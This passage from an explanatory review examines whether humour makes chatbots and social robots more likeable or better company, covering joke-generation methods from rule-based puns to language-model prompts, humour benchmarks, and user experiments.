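# Humour in Chatbots and Social Robots: Does Joking Make Them More Engaging or Better Company?

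## Why would anyone give a chatbot a sense of humour?

Conversational agents are programs that hold a conversation in text or speech, such as chatbots and voice assistants like Siri and Alexa. Social robots also have a body, so they can use gestures and facial expressions. Designers have been putting jokes into both for decades, usually hoping that people will like the machine more, and sometimes that they will talk to it longer or feel less alone. Computer scientists and psychologists have tested whether jokes have these effects, mostly in short experiments that compare a joking agent with one that does not joke.

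A developer might give a chatbot a sense of humour in the hope that users will rate it higher, talk to it for longer or come back the next week, but users might also find the jokes tiresome when they only want to change a flight. The companies behind the early voice assistants hired novelists to write funny answers, as Nijholt, Niculescu and colleagues describe in a 2017 survey of humour in human-computer interaction. Now, with a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to continue it, a line of instruction may be enough.

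The usual argument for giving a chatbot a sense of humour is that humour makes people more attractive to each other and people treat machines as social actors, so people should like a joking machine more than a humourless one. Nijholt made nearly this argument in *Conversational Agents, Humorous Act Construction, and Social Intelligence*, and called the step from people to machines an extrapolation.

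There is decent evidence that people like others who have a sense of humour. Bressler and Balshine cite several studies in which people say they prefer friends and partners with a good one. Experiments with strangers are stronger evidence than stated preferences, and *Laughing and liking* (2013) reports two studies of this kind. One reanalysed an older experiment in which strangers told each other about themselves and then rated each other on humour and other qualities. In the other, mixed-sex pairs did either humorous tasks or similar tasks without the humour. In both studies, humour was associated with liking and closeness, and the link was mediated by how much people enjoyed the meeting and how much they felt the other person liked them back. A chatbot can presumably make a conversation enjoyable, but it is less clear that it can make people feel liked when they remember that it is a program.

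Making people laugh does not seem to be enough, either. *In sync through laughter* recorded brain activity in pairs of strangers and found that a structured laughter task did not by itself bring the pairs closer. People who laughed more did like their partners more and shared more money with them, though that link appeared in only one of the two statistical analyses. The researchers suspect that much of the laughter was polite. Nijholt also points to research in which people who find the same things funny are drawn to each other, which suggests that a joke the user finds feeble could distance them from the agent.

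The claim about machines is called *computers as social actors*. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University based it on experiments in the 1990s, the best known of which tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer tutored students, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the tutor on that same computer, others on an identical machine in another room. People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks for the feedback than when a third party does, and the students did the same with the computer, rating it 5.6 out of 10 when they used the same machine and 4.5 when they used the other one. The Stanford group argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so social cues trigger social responses automatically, whatever a person knows about computers.

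If that is right, familiarity should make no difference. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) reran the politeness experiment with 132 people, where the original had ten in each group. Ratings were 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. Heyselaar interprets this to mean that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them, but also raises the possibility that people now assume computers share everything over a network and may have been polite to both.

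This probably doesn't undermine the case for a joking chatbot. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, treat desktop computers as an exception to the idea that computers are social actors, which they think otherwise holds. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) examines which configurations make a computer a social actor again. A chatbot that answers in fluent sentences gives far more social cues than a 1994 tutoring program that avoided even the word "I".

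*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies comparing agents with humans who performed equally well. Participants found the agents less likeable than the humans and had less sense that a real social partner was there. The gap in likeability was clear in customer service and games, but not significant in simple conversation. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert and colleagues, 2026) found that text from a language model built more closeness than text from people, but only when the model's text was labelled as written by a human.

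So people do respond to machines socially, though less strongly than they do to other people. The argument for jokes still holds if joking makes people like a machine more, as it does a person, even by a smaller amount. John Morkes, Hadyn Kernal and Nass tested this in 1999. Nijholt and colleagues also argue that a machine that looks or talks like a person raises expectations it cannot meet, and that laughing at its failings may help users put up with them, a reason that does not depend on liking the machine.

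Interface designers have traditionally opposed humour because they think a joke distracts users, makes them take the task less seriously and so makes the task longer. Nijholt and colleagues call the field undecided, because the studies they review found that humour left completion time and effort mostly unchanged. They write that the field neither recommends nor discourages humour for agents without a task. The designers' objection depends on there being a task. An extra minute of banter is a drawback in a banking app, but it is close to the whole point of a companion system, a program or robot that someone uses as a friend or regular company. A task also keeps users in a conversation even when the talk is dull, whereas an agent without a task has only its talk to keep them there.

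### What makes something funny

The answer to the old riddle "What time should you go to the dentist?" is "tooth-hurty". The listener expects a time of day, and the answer doesn't seem to be one until they hear "two-thirty" in it, and then both meanings fit. Humour researchers call this pattern *incongruity and its resolution*, in which something clashes with what the listener expected and a second interpretation makes sense of the clash. Puns follow the pattern closely, which is one reason programmers began with them.

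*Benign violation* is the idea that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time, which may explain why some jokes offend. *Computational research and the case for taking humor seriously* (Cowie, 2023) describes a similar proposal by Nijholt, that humour lies in patterns that are anomalous but not harmful. On this view, a joke needs something wrong in it, but becomes an insult if it does harm. Nijholt observes that the same joke can amuse friends and come across as abuse among strangers. A chatbot usually begins as a stranger, so it may offend with a joke that would be funny from a friend.

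Psychologists also sort humour by what it does for the person who uses it. The scheme that chatbot researchers most often borrow comes from the psychologist Rod Martin and colleagues, who published the Humor Styles Questionnaire in 2003. It has 32 statements, such as "I laugh and joke a lot with my friends", and people say how far they agree with each. As *Time to Renovate the Humor Styles Questionnaire* explains, the four styles form a two-by-two grid. Two are positive and two negative, and within each pair one mainly serves the joker and the other mainly serves the joker's relations with other people. Suppose a user tells a recipe chatbot that their bread has not risen:

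| Style | What the joker does | The chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | Amuses others, eases tension, brings people together | "It isn't flat, it's shy. Let's coax it up together." |
| Self-enhancing | Keeps a light view of their own troubles | "My third flop today. One more and I'll have invented the cracker." |
| Aggressive | Teases, ridicules or mocks | "Even the yeast gave up on you." |
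| Self-defeating | Puts themselves down to win others over | "You took baking advice from something that has never seen an oven." |

The grid needs some care when the joker is a machine. In Martin's questionnaire, people report their own habits, and the positive and negative labels reflect how those habits relate to their well-being. *No Laughing Matter* links the positive styles to happiness and social support, and some styles to loneliness and depression. These findings are about people who make such jokes, so they don't show how a user will feel on hearing one from a chatbot. Self-defeating humour in particular might be a bad habit in a person but still work well in a chatbot. The literature on the questionnaire separates it from healthy self-deprecation, but that distinction is hard to apply to one line of text.

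### Liking an agent, using it, having it as company

"Better" can mean several things when a developer asks whether jokes make an agent better, and the difference matters for reading the evidence.

Liking is the easiest to measure. After a conversation, participants rate the agent on a list of adjectives, and the researcher averages the answers into a likeability score. Heyselaar's participants used scales from 1 to 9 for words such as friendly, likable and warm, but also analytical and competent, and the analysis combined all the ratings into one score for how positive people felt. Zhou and colleagues separate likeability, meaning warmth and friendliness, from competence, meaning ability. They also complain that researchers keep writing their own questionnaires when tested ones exist. When two experiments both report that people "liked" the agent, they may have measured different things.

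*Social presence* is the feeling of being with another social being while using a machine. It is close to liking, but a person can feel strongly that somebody is there and not care for them much. Researchers measure both by questionnaire. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* distinguishes social presence from the idea of computers as social actors, which explains why people respond to a machine's cues. Social presence is the feeling that results.

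Engagement is how far a user takes part in an interaction and is willing to continue it. Researchers can measure it by counting turns of conversation, minutes, days on which the user returns, or the share of their time that users choose to spend on the jokes. They can also ask users directly. In *Activating Humans with Humor*, Dybala, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2009) asked "Do you want to continue the dialogue?" on a five-point scale. They also split engagement into positive and negative, because an angry user is engaged too. Counting turns alone doesn't capture that difference.

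Liking and engagement don't always go together. In the data that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people liked agents less than humans but were about as willing to interact with them again, although only six studies measured that willingness. Liking can also fade over time. Heyselaar describes an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot friend over three weeks. They began enthusiastically but rated it less likeable with each conversation, so a high rating on the first day is a poor guide to how much people will like a chatbot in the third week.

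Whether a chatbot is good company is hard to measure. Researchers usually test whether users become less lonely, with a questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose short version asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated. One cheerful conversation may lift someone's mood, but showing that a chatbot reduces loneliness requires measurements before and after weeks of use. It also requires a comparison group, because people often join such studies when they feel at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway.

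Researchers have hoped that joking chatbots could provide company almost since the first ones were built. Dybala and colleagues, at Hokkaido University in Japan, named keeping drivers awake and talking with lonely elderly people as two uses for programs that chat freely. They gave their chatbot puns because even a fluent program is useless if nobody wants to talk to it. Its testers were 13 university students.

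### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments like this invented one. A developer has two versions of the recipe chatbot, one that jokes and one that does not. The plain version is the *control condition*. Without it, nobody could tell whether a good rating came from the jokes or from the recipes. Forty volunteers, twenty with each version, rate the chatbot's likeability from 1 to 7. This is a *between-subjects* design because each person uses only one version. The joking version averages 5.2 and the plain one 4.6.

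Is a gap of 0.6 large? That depends on how much people differ anyway. Suppose the ratings in each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1.2. The *standardised difference* is the gap divided by the spread:

d = (5.2 − 4.6) / 1.2 = 0.5

This is Cohen's d. Hedges' g is the same figure with a slight correction for small samples, which here makes it 0.49. Zhou and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In their review, the gap between agents and humans was −0.35 for likeability and −0.28 for social presence. A difference of 0.5 is smaller than "medium" may suggest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the joking group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

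With only twenty people per version, a gap this size is not statistically significant by the conventional test, so the developer could not rule out luck. Heyselaar calculated that an experiment needs 64 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5, and many studies of joking agents are much smaller.

One remedy is a *within-subjects* design, in which everyone tries both versions, as the 13 Hokkaido students did. Some people give everything a 6 and others give nothing above a 4, and comparing each person with themselves removes that noise. If twenty people tried both chatbots and their ratings of the two were strongly correlated (0.8), the same gap of 0.6 would be clearly statistically significant. However, someone who talks to a joking chatbot and then a serious one can guess what the experiment is about and may try to give the answers they think the experimenters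 want. The first version also affects how people rate the second, so careful experimenters vary the order.

The study design can also change the reported effect size. When the same people rate both versions, some researchers divide the gap by the spread of the individual changes in rating, not by the spread of the ratings themselves. In this example, that raises the effect size from 0.5 to about 0.8, even though the ratings are the same.

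Dregger and colleagues fault earlier experiments on chatbot personality for having no control group. Choosing a suitable control also takes some thought. If the joking version adds a quip to each answer, its replies are longer and chattier, and users may just like chatty replies. If the quip replaces the answer, the joking version is less helpful. The fairest comparison is with an agent that is equally friendly and talkative but never tries to be funny. How close an experimenter can get to that depends on how the agent produces its jokes and where in the conversation it puts them.

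## How does an agent make a joke and choose when to tell it?

An agent's *joke module* is the part that produces jokes and decides when to tell them. The simplest kind is a list of jokes that people wrote in advance. Early voice assistants relied on such lists. Someone at the company has read every joke before a user hears it, so none should be unexpectedly offensive. But a prewritten joke is unrelated to what the user has just said, unless the writer anticipated the question, and it is less funny the second time.

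*Multiagent system for joke generation* (Dybala, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2010) describes a chatbot that asked users whether they wanted a joke and what it should be about, then fetched one from a database. This lets the user decide the timing but makes the joke less surprising. Dybala and colleagues doubted that this approach would work in Japanese, where people put puns into ordinary conversation to surprise the listener.

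### Puns by rule

Amin and Burghardt (2020), in *A Survey on Approaches to Computational Humor Generation*, explain that most early joke-writing programs combined a *template*, a sentence with gaps in it, with a *schema*, a rule for how the words in the gaps must relate to each other. The best known is JAPE, a riddle generator that Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie built in the 1990s. One of its templates was "What is [adjective] and [verb]?", with a noun phrase as the answer. Given "spring cabbage", JAPE looked in its dictionary for an adjective that suits a cabbage and a verb that suits the other meaning of "spring", and produced "What's green and bounces? A spring cabbage!" Schoolchildren rated some of its riddles about as funny as riddles written by people.

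Dan Loehr then connected JAPE to Elmo, a program that took part as a player in a text-based game. The riddles were unrelated to what the human players typed. Riddles are also awkward in conversation because the other person has to drop the subject and play along.

Hans Wim Tinholt and Anton Nijholt wrote a program that deliberately misunderstood the user's sentences. If a user said the cops had arrested the demonstrators because they were violent, it could ask whether the cops were the violent ones. A joke like that fits the conversation, but people rarely say sentences that allow it, so the researchers had to give up their plan to test the program with users.

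The Hokkaido pun generator had to fit its jokes to the conversation and also find something to joke about in most sentences. Japanese helps, because so many of its words sound alike. Dybala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the chatbot to come and see a movie. The program worked as follows:

1. It picked a base word from the user's sentence, usually a noun. Here that was *eiga*, "movie".
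2. It altered the sound of the word according to patterns found in Japanese puns and listed the results. The simplest pattern changes nothing and looks for another word with the same sound. *Eiga* can also mean "glory".
3. It searched the web for each candidate and kept the one with the most hits, which was "glory".
4. It looked up that word in an online collection of sentences and cut out part of one, starting from the word itself: *eiga wo hokotta*, "was glorious".
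5. It replied *Eiga to ieba eiga wo hokotta*, which is roughly "Speaking of movies, it was glorious".

The researchers translated the joke as "Speaking of movies, it was really moving!", replacing the Japanese pun with an English one. If the program found no candidate, it chose a random pun from a database.

By 2010 the chatbot had seven sound patterns for making puns. It could keep a word such as *katana*, a sword, as it was, add a sound at the start (*akatana*), in the middle (*kataana*) or at the end (*katanai*), drop the last sound (*kata*) or an inner one (*kana*), or swap a sound for a similar one (*gatana*). When a user complained about frogs, *kaeru*, it added a sound at the start to get *tsukaeru*, "can use", and answered: "Speaking of frogs, we could use that!" The researchers also stopped searching for sentences and put every pun into a stock frame, "Speaking of A, it's B", because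 human-written sentences might have made the chatbot seem more human than it was, and human-likeness was one of the things they were testing.

This procedure doesn't measure whether the pun is funny. The number of web hits only shows that a word is common, so the user will probably know it. A good pun also needs its second meaning to make some sense in the conversation, and the program doesn't check for that. Glory more or less suits a movie, but the frog reply works by sound alone.

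### A joke in every third reply, or only when the user is unhappy

At first, agents told jokes on a fixed schedule. The Hokkaido chatbot replaced every third reply with a pun, a rate the researchers chose after small trials. This suits an experiment because everybody gets jokes at the same known rate. But the joking version loses a third of its ordinary answers, and a pun can come in reply to any sentence, however serious.

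In 2010 Dybala and colleagues replaced the fixed rate with a rule based on the user's emotion. A program called ML-Ask first looks for signs of feeling in the sentence, such as exclamation marks, interjections and emphatic endings. If it finds none, it treats the sentence as neutral. Otherwise, it searches for words from a list of emotional expressions, sorted into ten types such as joy, fear and sorrow, and labels the sentence positive or negative. The chatbot makes a pun if the user's state is negative or neutral, and otherwise gives an ordinary reply.

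The researchers reasoned that humour can improve a bad or flat mood, but that a happy user does not need it. They cite experiments in which a funny video reduced people's distress and anxiety. They also ruled out jokes when ML-Ask detected emotion in a sentence but could not tell which emotion it was, because they needed to know the user's starting mood to measure how it changed.

The rule suits someone who hates frogs. But if a user writes that their father died on Tuesday, with no exclamation mark or emphatic ending, the published rules class the sentence as neutral and the chatbot makes a pun, quite possibly on the word "father". If the user writes emphatically that they are terribly sad, the rules class the sentence as negative and the chatbot again makes a pun. Yet it gives a straight answer to "It's warm today, isn't it?", because the ending signals feeling but the sentence contains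 no emotion word.

The evidence from funny videos doesn't cover this case, because the pun generator, unlike a video, builds its joke out of the user's own words. A grieving person could easily take that as a sign that nobody is listening. The researchers could have avoided the worst of this fairly easily, since ML-Ask already separated sorrow and fear from milder feelings, but the joke rule didn't use that distinction. They tested the chatbot on 13 students, who preferred it to a version without jokes. That result doesn't show how someone in real distress would react, and Dybala and colleagues had lonely elderly people in mind as possible users.

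### A comedy writer's method

Joe Toplyn, a television comedy writer, thought that programs like these lacked a proper theory of how to write a joke. *Witscript* (Toplyn, 2023) divides the kind of joke that opens late-night shows into three parts. The *topic* is the statement that the joke is about. The *punch line* is a surprise at the end that turns out to follow from the topic. The *angle* is the words that connect the two. In a conversation, the user's sentence can serve as the topic, so the program only has to supply the angle and the punch line.

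If a user mentions a flower that smells like a corpse and is about to bloom, Witscript picks out the two nouns least likely to appear together, "flower" and "corpse", because an odd pair catches the attention. It lists fifty words associated with each noun, then pairs words across the two lists and scores each pair for wordplay. It gives points for similar spelling or sound, shared first consonants, rhyme, matching endings, an equal number of syllables, and hard consonants such as *k* and *p*, which comedy writers believe are funny. The highest-scoring pair is "garden carcass". A small language model that Toplyn had trained on about 37,000 television jokes then works backwards from this punch line to fill in the words leading up to it. The reply is "Flower corpse? Heh, so now it smells like a garden carcass." Witscript repeats the two nouns at the start so that the user can see the connection.

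If no pair of words scores well enough, Witscript doesn't reply. Toplyn tried it on the opening lines of 20 of his own jokes, and it answered 13. Paid raters then marked each reply from 1 (not a joke) to 4 (a very good joke). Witscript's replies got a 3 or a 4 in 41.5 per cent of the ratings. The figure was 85.1 per cent for Toplyn's own punch lines and 17.9 per cent for an ordinary chatbot's replies.

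Witscript's replies got some of their marks for being structured like jokes. One reply, about illegal marijuana in national forests, ended "so now he wants to be not in Canada cannabis", and still averaged 2.27. Toplyn concedes that raters may read more sense into a well-formed joke than it contains.

*Witscript 2* (2023) describes the next version, which made jokes without wordplay by drawing on the general knowledge of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. *Witscript 3* (Toplyn, 2023) combined the two approaches. The program sends GPT-3 a separate request for each step, so a developer can inspect or change any step. When told that the authorities had caught two pigs wandering around San Antonio, it listed associations for "pigs" and "San Antonio", joined "sausage" to "The Alamo", and replied, "They were taken to the Alamo Sausage Company." The puns still came from older code, because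 GPT-3 was poor at tasks that depended on sound.

For comparison, Toplyn gave GPT-3 a single instruction, "You want to be funny", followed by the user's sentence. Raters judged 33.8 per cent of those replies to be jokes, against 44.1 per cent for Witscript 3. He concluded that combining joke-writing rules with a language model works better than simply telling the model to be funny. The test used 13 sentences and a 2022 model, and newer models have weakened that conclusion.

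### Telling a language model to be funny

Today a joke module can be a *prompt*, a paragraph of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. For the recipe chatbot in the earlier example, it might read: "You are a cheerful baking assistant. When the user reports a small mishap, add one short joke at your own expense. Never make fun of the user, and don't joke if they seem upset." This prompt sets a humour style (self-defeating), a target and a timing rule. Developers often add a few sample jokes for the model to imitate. BAHAHA (2026) gave a model examples inspired by comedians, had it write up to 50 jokes for each request in 15 styles, and used a smaller model and a person to pick the best.

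A language model can draw on the whole conversation when it makes a joke. If a user said their loaf hadn't risen, the Hokkaido generator would have taken the word "bread" and looked for something that sounds like it. A language model could joke about the yeast, or about last week's loaf if the user had mentioned that it came out like a cracker.

Developers have less control over jokes that a model writes during a conversation, because nobody can read them in advance. Toplyn made this complaint about Meena, a Google chatbot that came up with "Horses go to Hayvard" without any prompting to be funny. Its developers had not built it to joke, so they couldn't set how often it joked or when. A prompt helps, but the model still has to judge what counts as a small mishap and whether someone "seems upset". It will judge this better than a program that counts exclamation marks, but a developer can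 no longer look up a rule to see what it will do. Experimenters have a related problem, since every participant in the joking condition gets different jokes.

Developers regain some control by checking the output. BVAHAHA (2026) runs each joke through filters called Gatekeepers, which check for hate speech and excessive emotional intensity and send the joke back for revision if they find either. These filters don't catch harmless jokes told at the wrong moment.

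A model with nothing to respond to also tends to reuse old jokes. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than nine in ten answers were repeats of the same 25 jokes. Much of the later testing has therefore required models to joke about something specific.

### What 3.3 out of 5 means

Jonas Sjöbergh and Kenji Araki, also at Hokkaido, had a program write comedy routines for a pair of small robots. Thirty-three people scored two routines each from 1 (boring) to 5 (funny), and the average was 3.3. In Sjöbergh and Araki (2010), *What Does 3.3 Mean?*, they admit that the number alone can't show whether the routines were any good. An earlier version had scored 2.8, but with different raters. The same person may score the same joke differently on another day, and people found a joke funnier when a robot read it to them than when they read it on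 paper. The researchers also had no baseline. They considered filling their joke patterns with random words, but feared the results would be so dull to read that their unpaid raters would quit.

The researchers entered the program in a Tokyo contest for silly robots, with a prize of 500,000 yen. It reached the final, where it competed against five acts that people had made by hand, before about 200 paying spectators. The audience laughed in the right places, but another act won. In blog posts about the evening, the researchers counted 25 positive remarks about their act, the most of any finalist, and 5 negative ones, nearly all complaining that the jokes were too dirty with children in the room.

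This was a generous test of the program, because the researchers had chosen the best jokes, ordered them and written the links between them. A later part of the show was fully automatic, with the audience shouting out words. When a small girl named a cartoon character that the program did not recognise, it gave its error message, roughly "La la la, I cannot hear you", and got a big laugh. Evidently laughter isn't a reliable measure of a joke's quality either.

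Professional joke writers also disagree about what is funny. Toplyn and Amir (2026), in *JEST*, asked seven of them to rate 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny), according to how a typical American adult would react. The strictest writer's scores averaged 0.35, and the most generous writer's averaged 1.74. All seven gave the same score to only one text in five. They agreed more on which texts were funnier than others, so the average of their scores still gives a usable ranking.

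For the final benchmark, Toplyn and Amir kept the three writers who spread their scores most evenly, who were also the most generous. They argue that a friendly chatbot should lean towards laughing at its user's jokes. That seems a reasonable way for a chatbot to behave, but it makes the benchmark more lenient than professional comedy writers generally are. All three writers gave a 2 to a late-2025 Witscript joke about pyjamas that pass for office clothes, so that anyone who loses their job is already dressed for bed.

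Researchers often get around the problem with rating scales by showing people two jokes and asking which is funnier, so that a strict rater and a generous one can agree. From many such votes, they calculate a rating for each joke writer, much as chess federations do for players. These ratings are only relative, so the top-rated writer may still not be funny.

### How funny current models are

The largest recent contest of this kind is Task 1 of SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series of shared tests for language software. It is called MWAHAHA, short for Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate. Under the rules in *MWAHAHA* (2025), each joke had to include two words that rarely occur together or respond to a given news headline, so that programs could not just copy old jokes from the web. Teams could enter in English, Spanish or Chinese, and another part of the task was to write captions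 for short moving images. The organisers collected votes from paid raters and the public online, and gave systems the same rank if the votes showed no reliable difference between them.

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joke-writing contest with 37 teams. Many built elaborate systems that wrote large numbers of jokes and ranked them, or trained a model on humour. The organisers' own entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest, and most of the elaborate systems that scored higher did so by less than the margin of error. Four years earlier, Toplyn's step-by-step method had clearly beaten a bare prompt, but with a 2025 model the elaborate systems added little that voters could detect.

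Judging how good the resulting jokes are requires a comparison with people. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2026) made one in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, using *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a set topic. They took 200 topics from two websites where people post answers and vote on them, and had three language models answer the same topics. Japanese raters then scored the answers from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including overall funniness and empathy, meaning how far a reader can relate to the answer.

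| Answer | Funniness | Relatability |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes on the website | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1, told to be serious | 0.98 | 2.02 |

The models scored between the weakest and the average human answers. Gemini was only slightly below the average human answer, with a standardised difference of about 0.16. It was more than 1 below the top answers, but those had beaten at least nine rivals on one website or at least 99 on the other, while the model got a single try. Even the top answers scored only 2.56 out of 4, so these scores shouldn't be read as exam marks. GPT-4.1 was more relatable when it was serious than when it was joking, which might matter more for a chatbot meant to be company than for one that only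 has to be clever.

Models do better in some genres. Jens Lemmens and colleagues report a blind test of celebrity roasts, in which comedians insult a guest of honour (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor*, edited by Miller, Amir and colleagues, 2026). Readers rated insults by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, no differently from those by professional comedians. Insults may be easier to get right than *oogiri*, since a roast has a known target and stock moves that a model can copy. But most developers don't want a companion that is good at insulting people.

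All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be funnier. Few researchers can afford to have people read thousands of jokes, so they often use another language model as the judge, and its choices can differ from people's. *HumorGen* (2026) reports that in tests on the SemEval headlines, a judge built on Meta's Llama model preferred GPT-5 in 605 of 699 comparisons, but people might not show the same preference. In the same workshop collection, Jatin Agrawal and Radhika Mamidi describe jokes from five versions of the Qwen3 model, the largest about thirty times the size of the smallest. The model judge ranked the versions exactly in order of size. People saw no significant difference overall, though they favoured the largest version on the topics where they agreed with each other. Joke length and the order of the two jokes also affected the judge's choices.

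*Cards Against LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split in a party game where players pick the funniest of ten cards. Over 9,894 rounds, five leading models matched the human choice only modestly more often than chance, and they agreed with each other far more than with people.

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), whose team came first in English and Chinese at SemEval, put most of their effort into choosing between jokes, because they thought this was hard and writing plausible jokes was now easy. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, they had several models write 50 jokes for every request. When they simply asked a model which of two jokes was better, its answer matched the human choice only 32 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. They then built a judge that scores each pair of jokes on 17 features, such as dark humour or a clear punch line, and learns from human votes how much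 each feature counts. It matched the human choice 64 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on where the votes came from.

The improvement did not always carry over to other audiences. A judge that had learned from votes on the discussion site Reddit predicted 83 per cent of Reddit's choices but only 51 or 52 per cent of those made by two other groups of raters. Judges that learned from those other groups were more accurate for groups they had not learned from, at 61 to 72 per cent. So if a developer uses ratings from one group to choose a chatbot's best jokes, another group may not find them funny.

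## Do people like an agent more when it jokes?

A chatbot's jokes are worth including if users like it more than they would have liked a serious version, even if the jokes are not as funny as a comedian's. In 1999, John Morkes, Hadyn Kernal and Clifford Nass tested whether joking has this effect in a pair of experiments that many later researchers take as their starting point.

### The same advice, with and without a joke

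Participants worked on the Desert Survival Problem, in which people imagine they are stranded in a desert and rank a list of objects by usefulness. A partner in another room commented on their choices over a computer network. The partner was always a program with prewritten comments, which included jokes for some participants. Kulms, Kopp and Krämer (2014) quote an example in *Let's Be Serious and Have a Laugh*. The partner advises ranking the mirror lower because it is probably too small to signal to rescuers, and the joking version adds that the mirror "offers endless opportunity for self-reflection".

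In one experiment, researchers told participants that their partner was a person. Those whose partner joked liked it more, felt more similar to it and reported cooperating with it more. They also joked more themselves and wrote more sociably. The jokes did not affect how long participants took or how much effort they put in, although designers had long worried that humour would distract users.

In the other experiment, participants knew that their partner was a computer. People who got jokes still liked the computer more, laughed more and joked back more. But they were less sociable, laughed less, felt less similar to their partner and spent less time on the task than people who believed they had a human partner.

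In this last result, jokes made people who knew they had a computer partner more sociable and more inclined to laugh. Ceha, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?*, summarise it as though a computer's jokes had the opposite effect, but the difference they describe was between the two experiments.

Another possible problem is that the joking comments were longer, so people may have just liked a chattier partner. Morkes (2000), in *Effects of Humor in Task-Oriented Human-Computer Interaction and Computer-Mediated Communication*, describes two follow-up experiments that help to settle this by adding a version with jokes that people found unfunny. When participants thought the partner was human, the unfunny jokes did little better than no jokes. They were presumably as long as the funny ones, so length is unlikely to explain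 the gain in liking. The unfunny jokes didn't worsen people's mood or affect what they remembered, but people replied to them less sociably. The results with the computer partner were similar.

In the follow-ups, people liked the supposed human less than the computer, even though they laughed more with the human and felt more similar to it. Perhaps they blamed a person for a bad joke but excused a machine.

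The original study is good evidence for humour in a fairly narrow case, where the agent is useful, the joke is about what the user is doing, and the joke follows the advice without replacing it. Nijholt made a broader claim in *Computers that Smile*, calling the study strong evidence for putting humour into interfaces.

### Reading a joke and receiving one

Twenty-five people read logs of conversations between a user and two virtual tour guides. Both guides gave the same information, but one added puns, jokes and fun facts collected from websites. Readers found this guide funnier and its answers more interesting, and they significantly preferred it when asked to choose between the two. The researchers inferred that humour makes an agent more likeable.

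That inference goes a little too far. Someone reading a log isn't trying to find a museum before it closes, so a joke doesn't hold them up. The readers also saw both guides, so they could easily guess what the experiment was about. An odd fact about a city can make an answer more interesting even if nobody finds it funny. The result does show that people enjoy reading a funny transcript more than a plain one, but not that they like the agent more.

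In an experiment reported in *Should Your Chatbot Joke?* (Lekaviciute, Auruskeviciene and Reardon, 2023), participants talked briefly to a chatbot in an invented online gift shop. It greeted them with either a humorous message or a neutral one of similar length, and they typed a reply. They then rated how attached, bonded and connected to the chatbot they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The humorous greeting raised the average rating by 0.54 points, a standardised difference of about 0.5.

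One greeting seems too little to make people feel bonded to a gift shop's chatbot, so some may have been using the scale to say that they liked it. The researchers analysed only 103 of their 227 participants, mostly because many of the others had typed something that didn't fit the task. They kept 48 per cent of the group that got the humorous greeting and 45 per cent of the group that got the neutral one, so the exclusions don't obviously favour the jokes. Still, the result describes people who were willing to go along with an imaginary shopping trip.

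### A joking opponent

In the desert exercise, the partner and the participant wanted the same thing. Kulms and colleagues tested what happens when their interests conflict. Eighty people played an investment game against a talking animated character. In each round, both players chose between two projects, green and blue. If both chose green, they got €5 each, and if both chose blue, they got €4 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose blue got €7 and the other €3. A player therefore always earns more in any one round by choosing blue, but both earn less if they both choose blue than if they cooperate by choosing green. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, often used to study cooperation. The payoffs were points towards a chance of winning a €25 voucher, and the researchers told players to maximise their own score.

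The character commented on the game between rounds. The serious version told the player not to get distracted by it, and the joking version added "Attention, behind you!" Where the serious one praised the player for understanding the game, the joking one said, "You can read the Matrix like no other." The character mostly cooperated with half of the players and mostly didn't cooperate with the other half.

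Players rated the joking character funnier than the serious one (3.29 versus 2.64 out of 5) and reported more smiling and laughing, but they did not cooperate more with it. They did cooperate more when the character itself cooperated, choosing the cooperative project about 12 times in 38 rounds, compared with 9 when the character was selfish.

Players also judged the joking character to be slightly less cooperative than the serious one, although both followed the same rules for choosing projects. Kulms and colleagues suggest that the jokes made the character seem not to take the game seriously. Teasing may also sound different coming from a rival. One joke was that the previous player had been too weak even for Uno, which a losing player might well hear as gloating. This could explain why people found a joking partner more cooperative in the desert exercise but less cooperative in this game.

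Kulms and colleagues didn't ask directly how much players liked the character. Their closest measure was a set of questions about rapport, which they turned into five scores. Only one score changed with the jokes. Players found the game less awkward with the joking character, a fairly large standardised difference of about 0.7. Their mood was no better. So in this game the jokes made the character more comfortable to deal with, but didn't make people trust it with their points.

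### An introduction for older people

The largest of these experiments found no effect. In *No Joke*, Li and Seaborn (2024) showed 249 Japanese adults aged 65 to 80 a video in which an animated woman called Mikan introduced herself as a personal assistant. She laughed, smiled or kept a neutral face, depending on the version. In every version she joked about her name, which is a kind of orange, saying that she was not the edible kind but loved oranges. Only the laughing Mikan told a second joke, about a computer that felt cold because someone had left Windows open.

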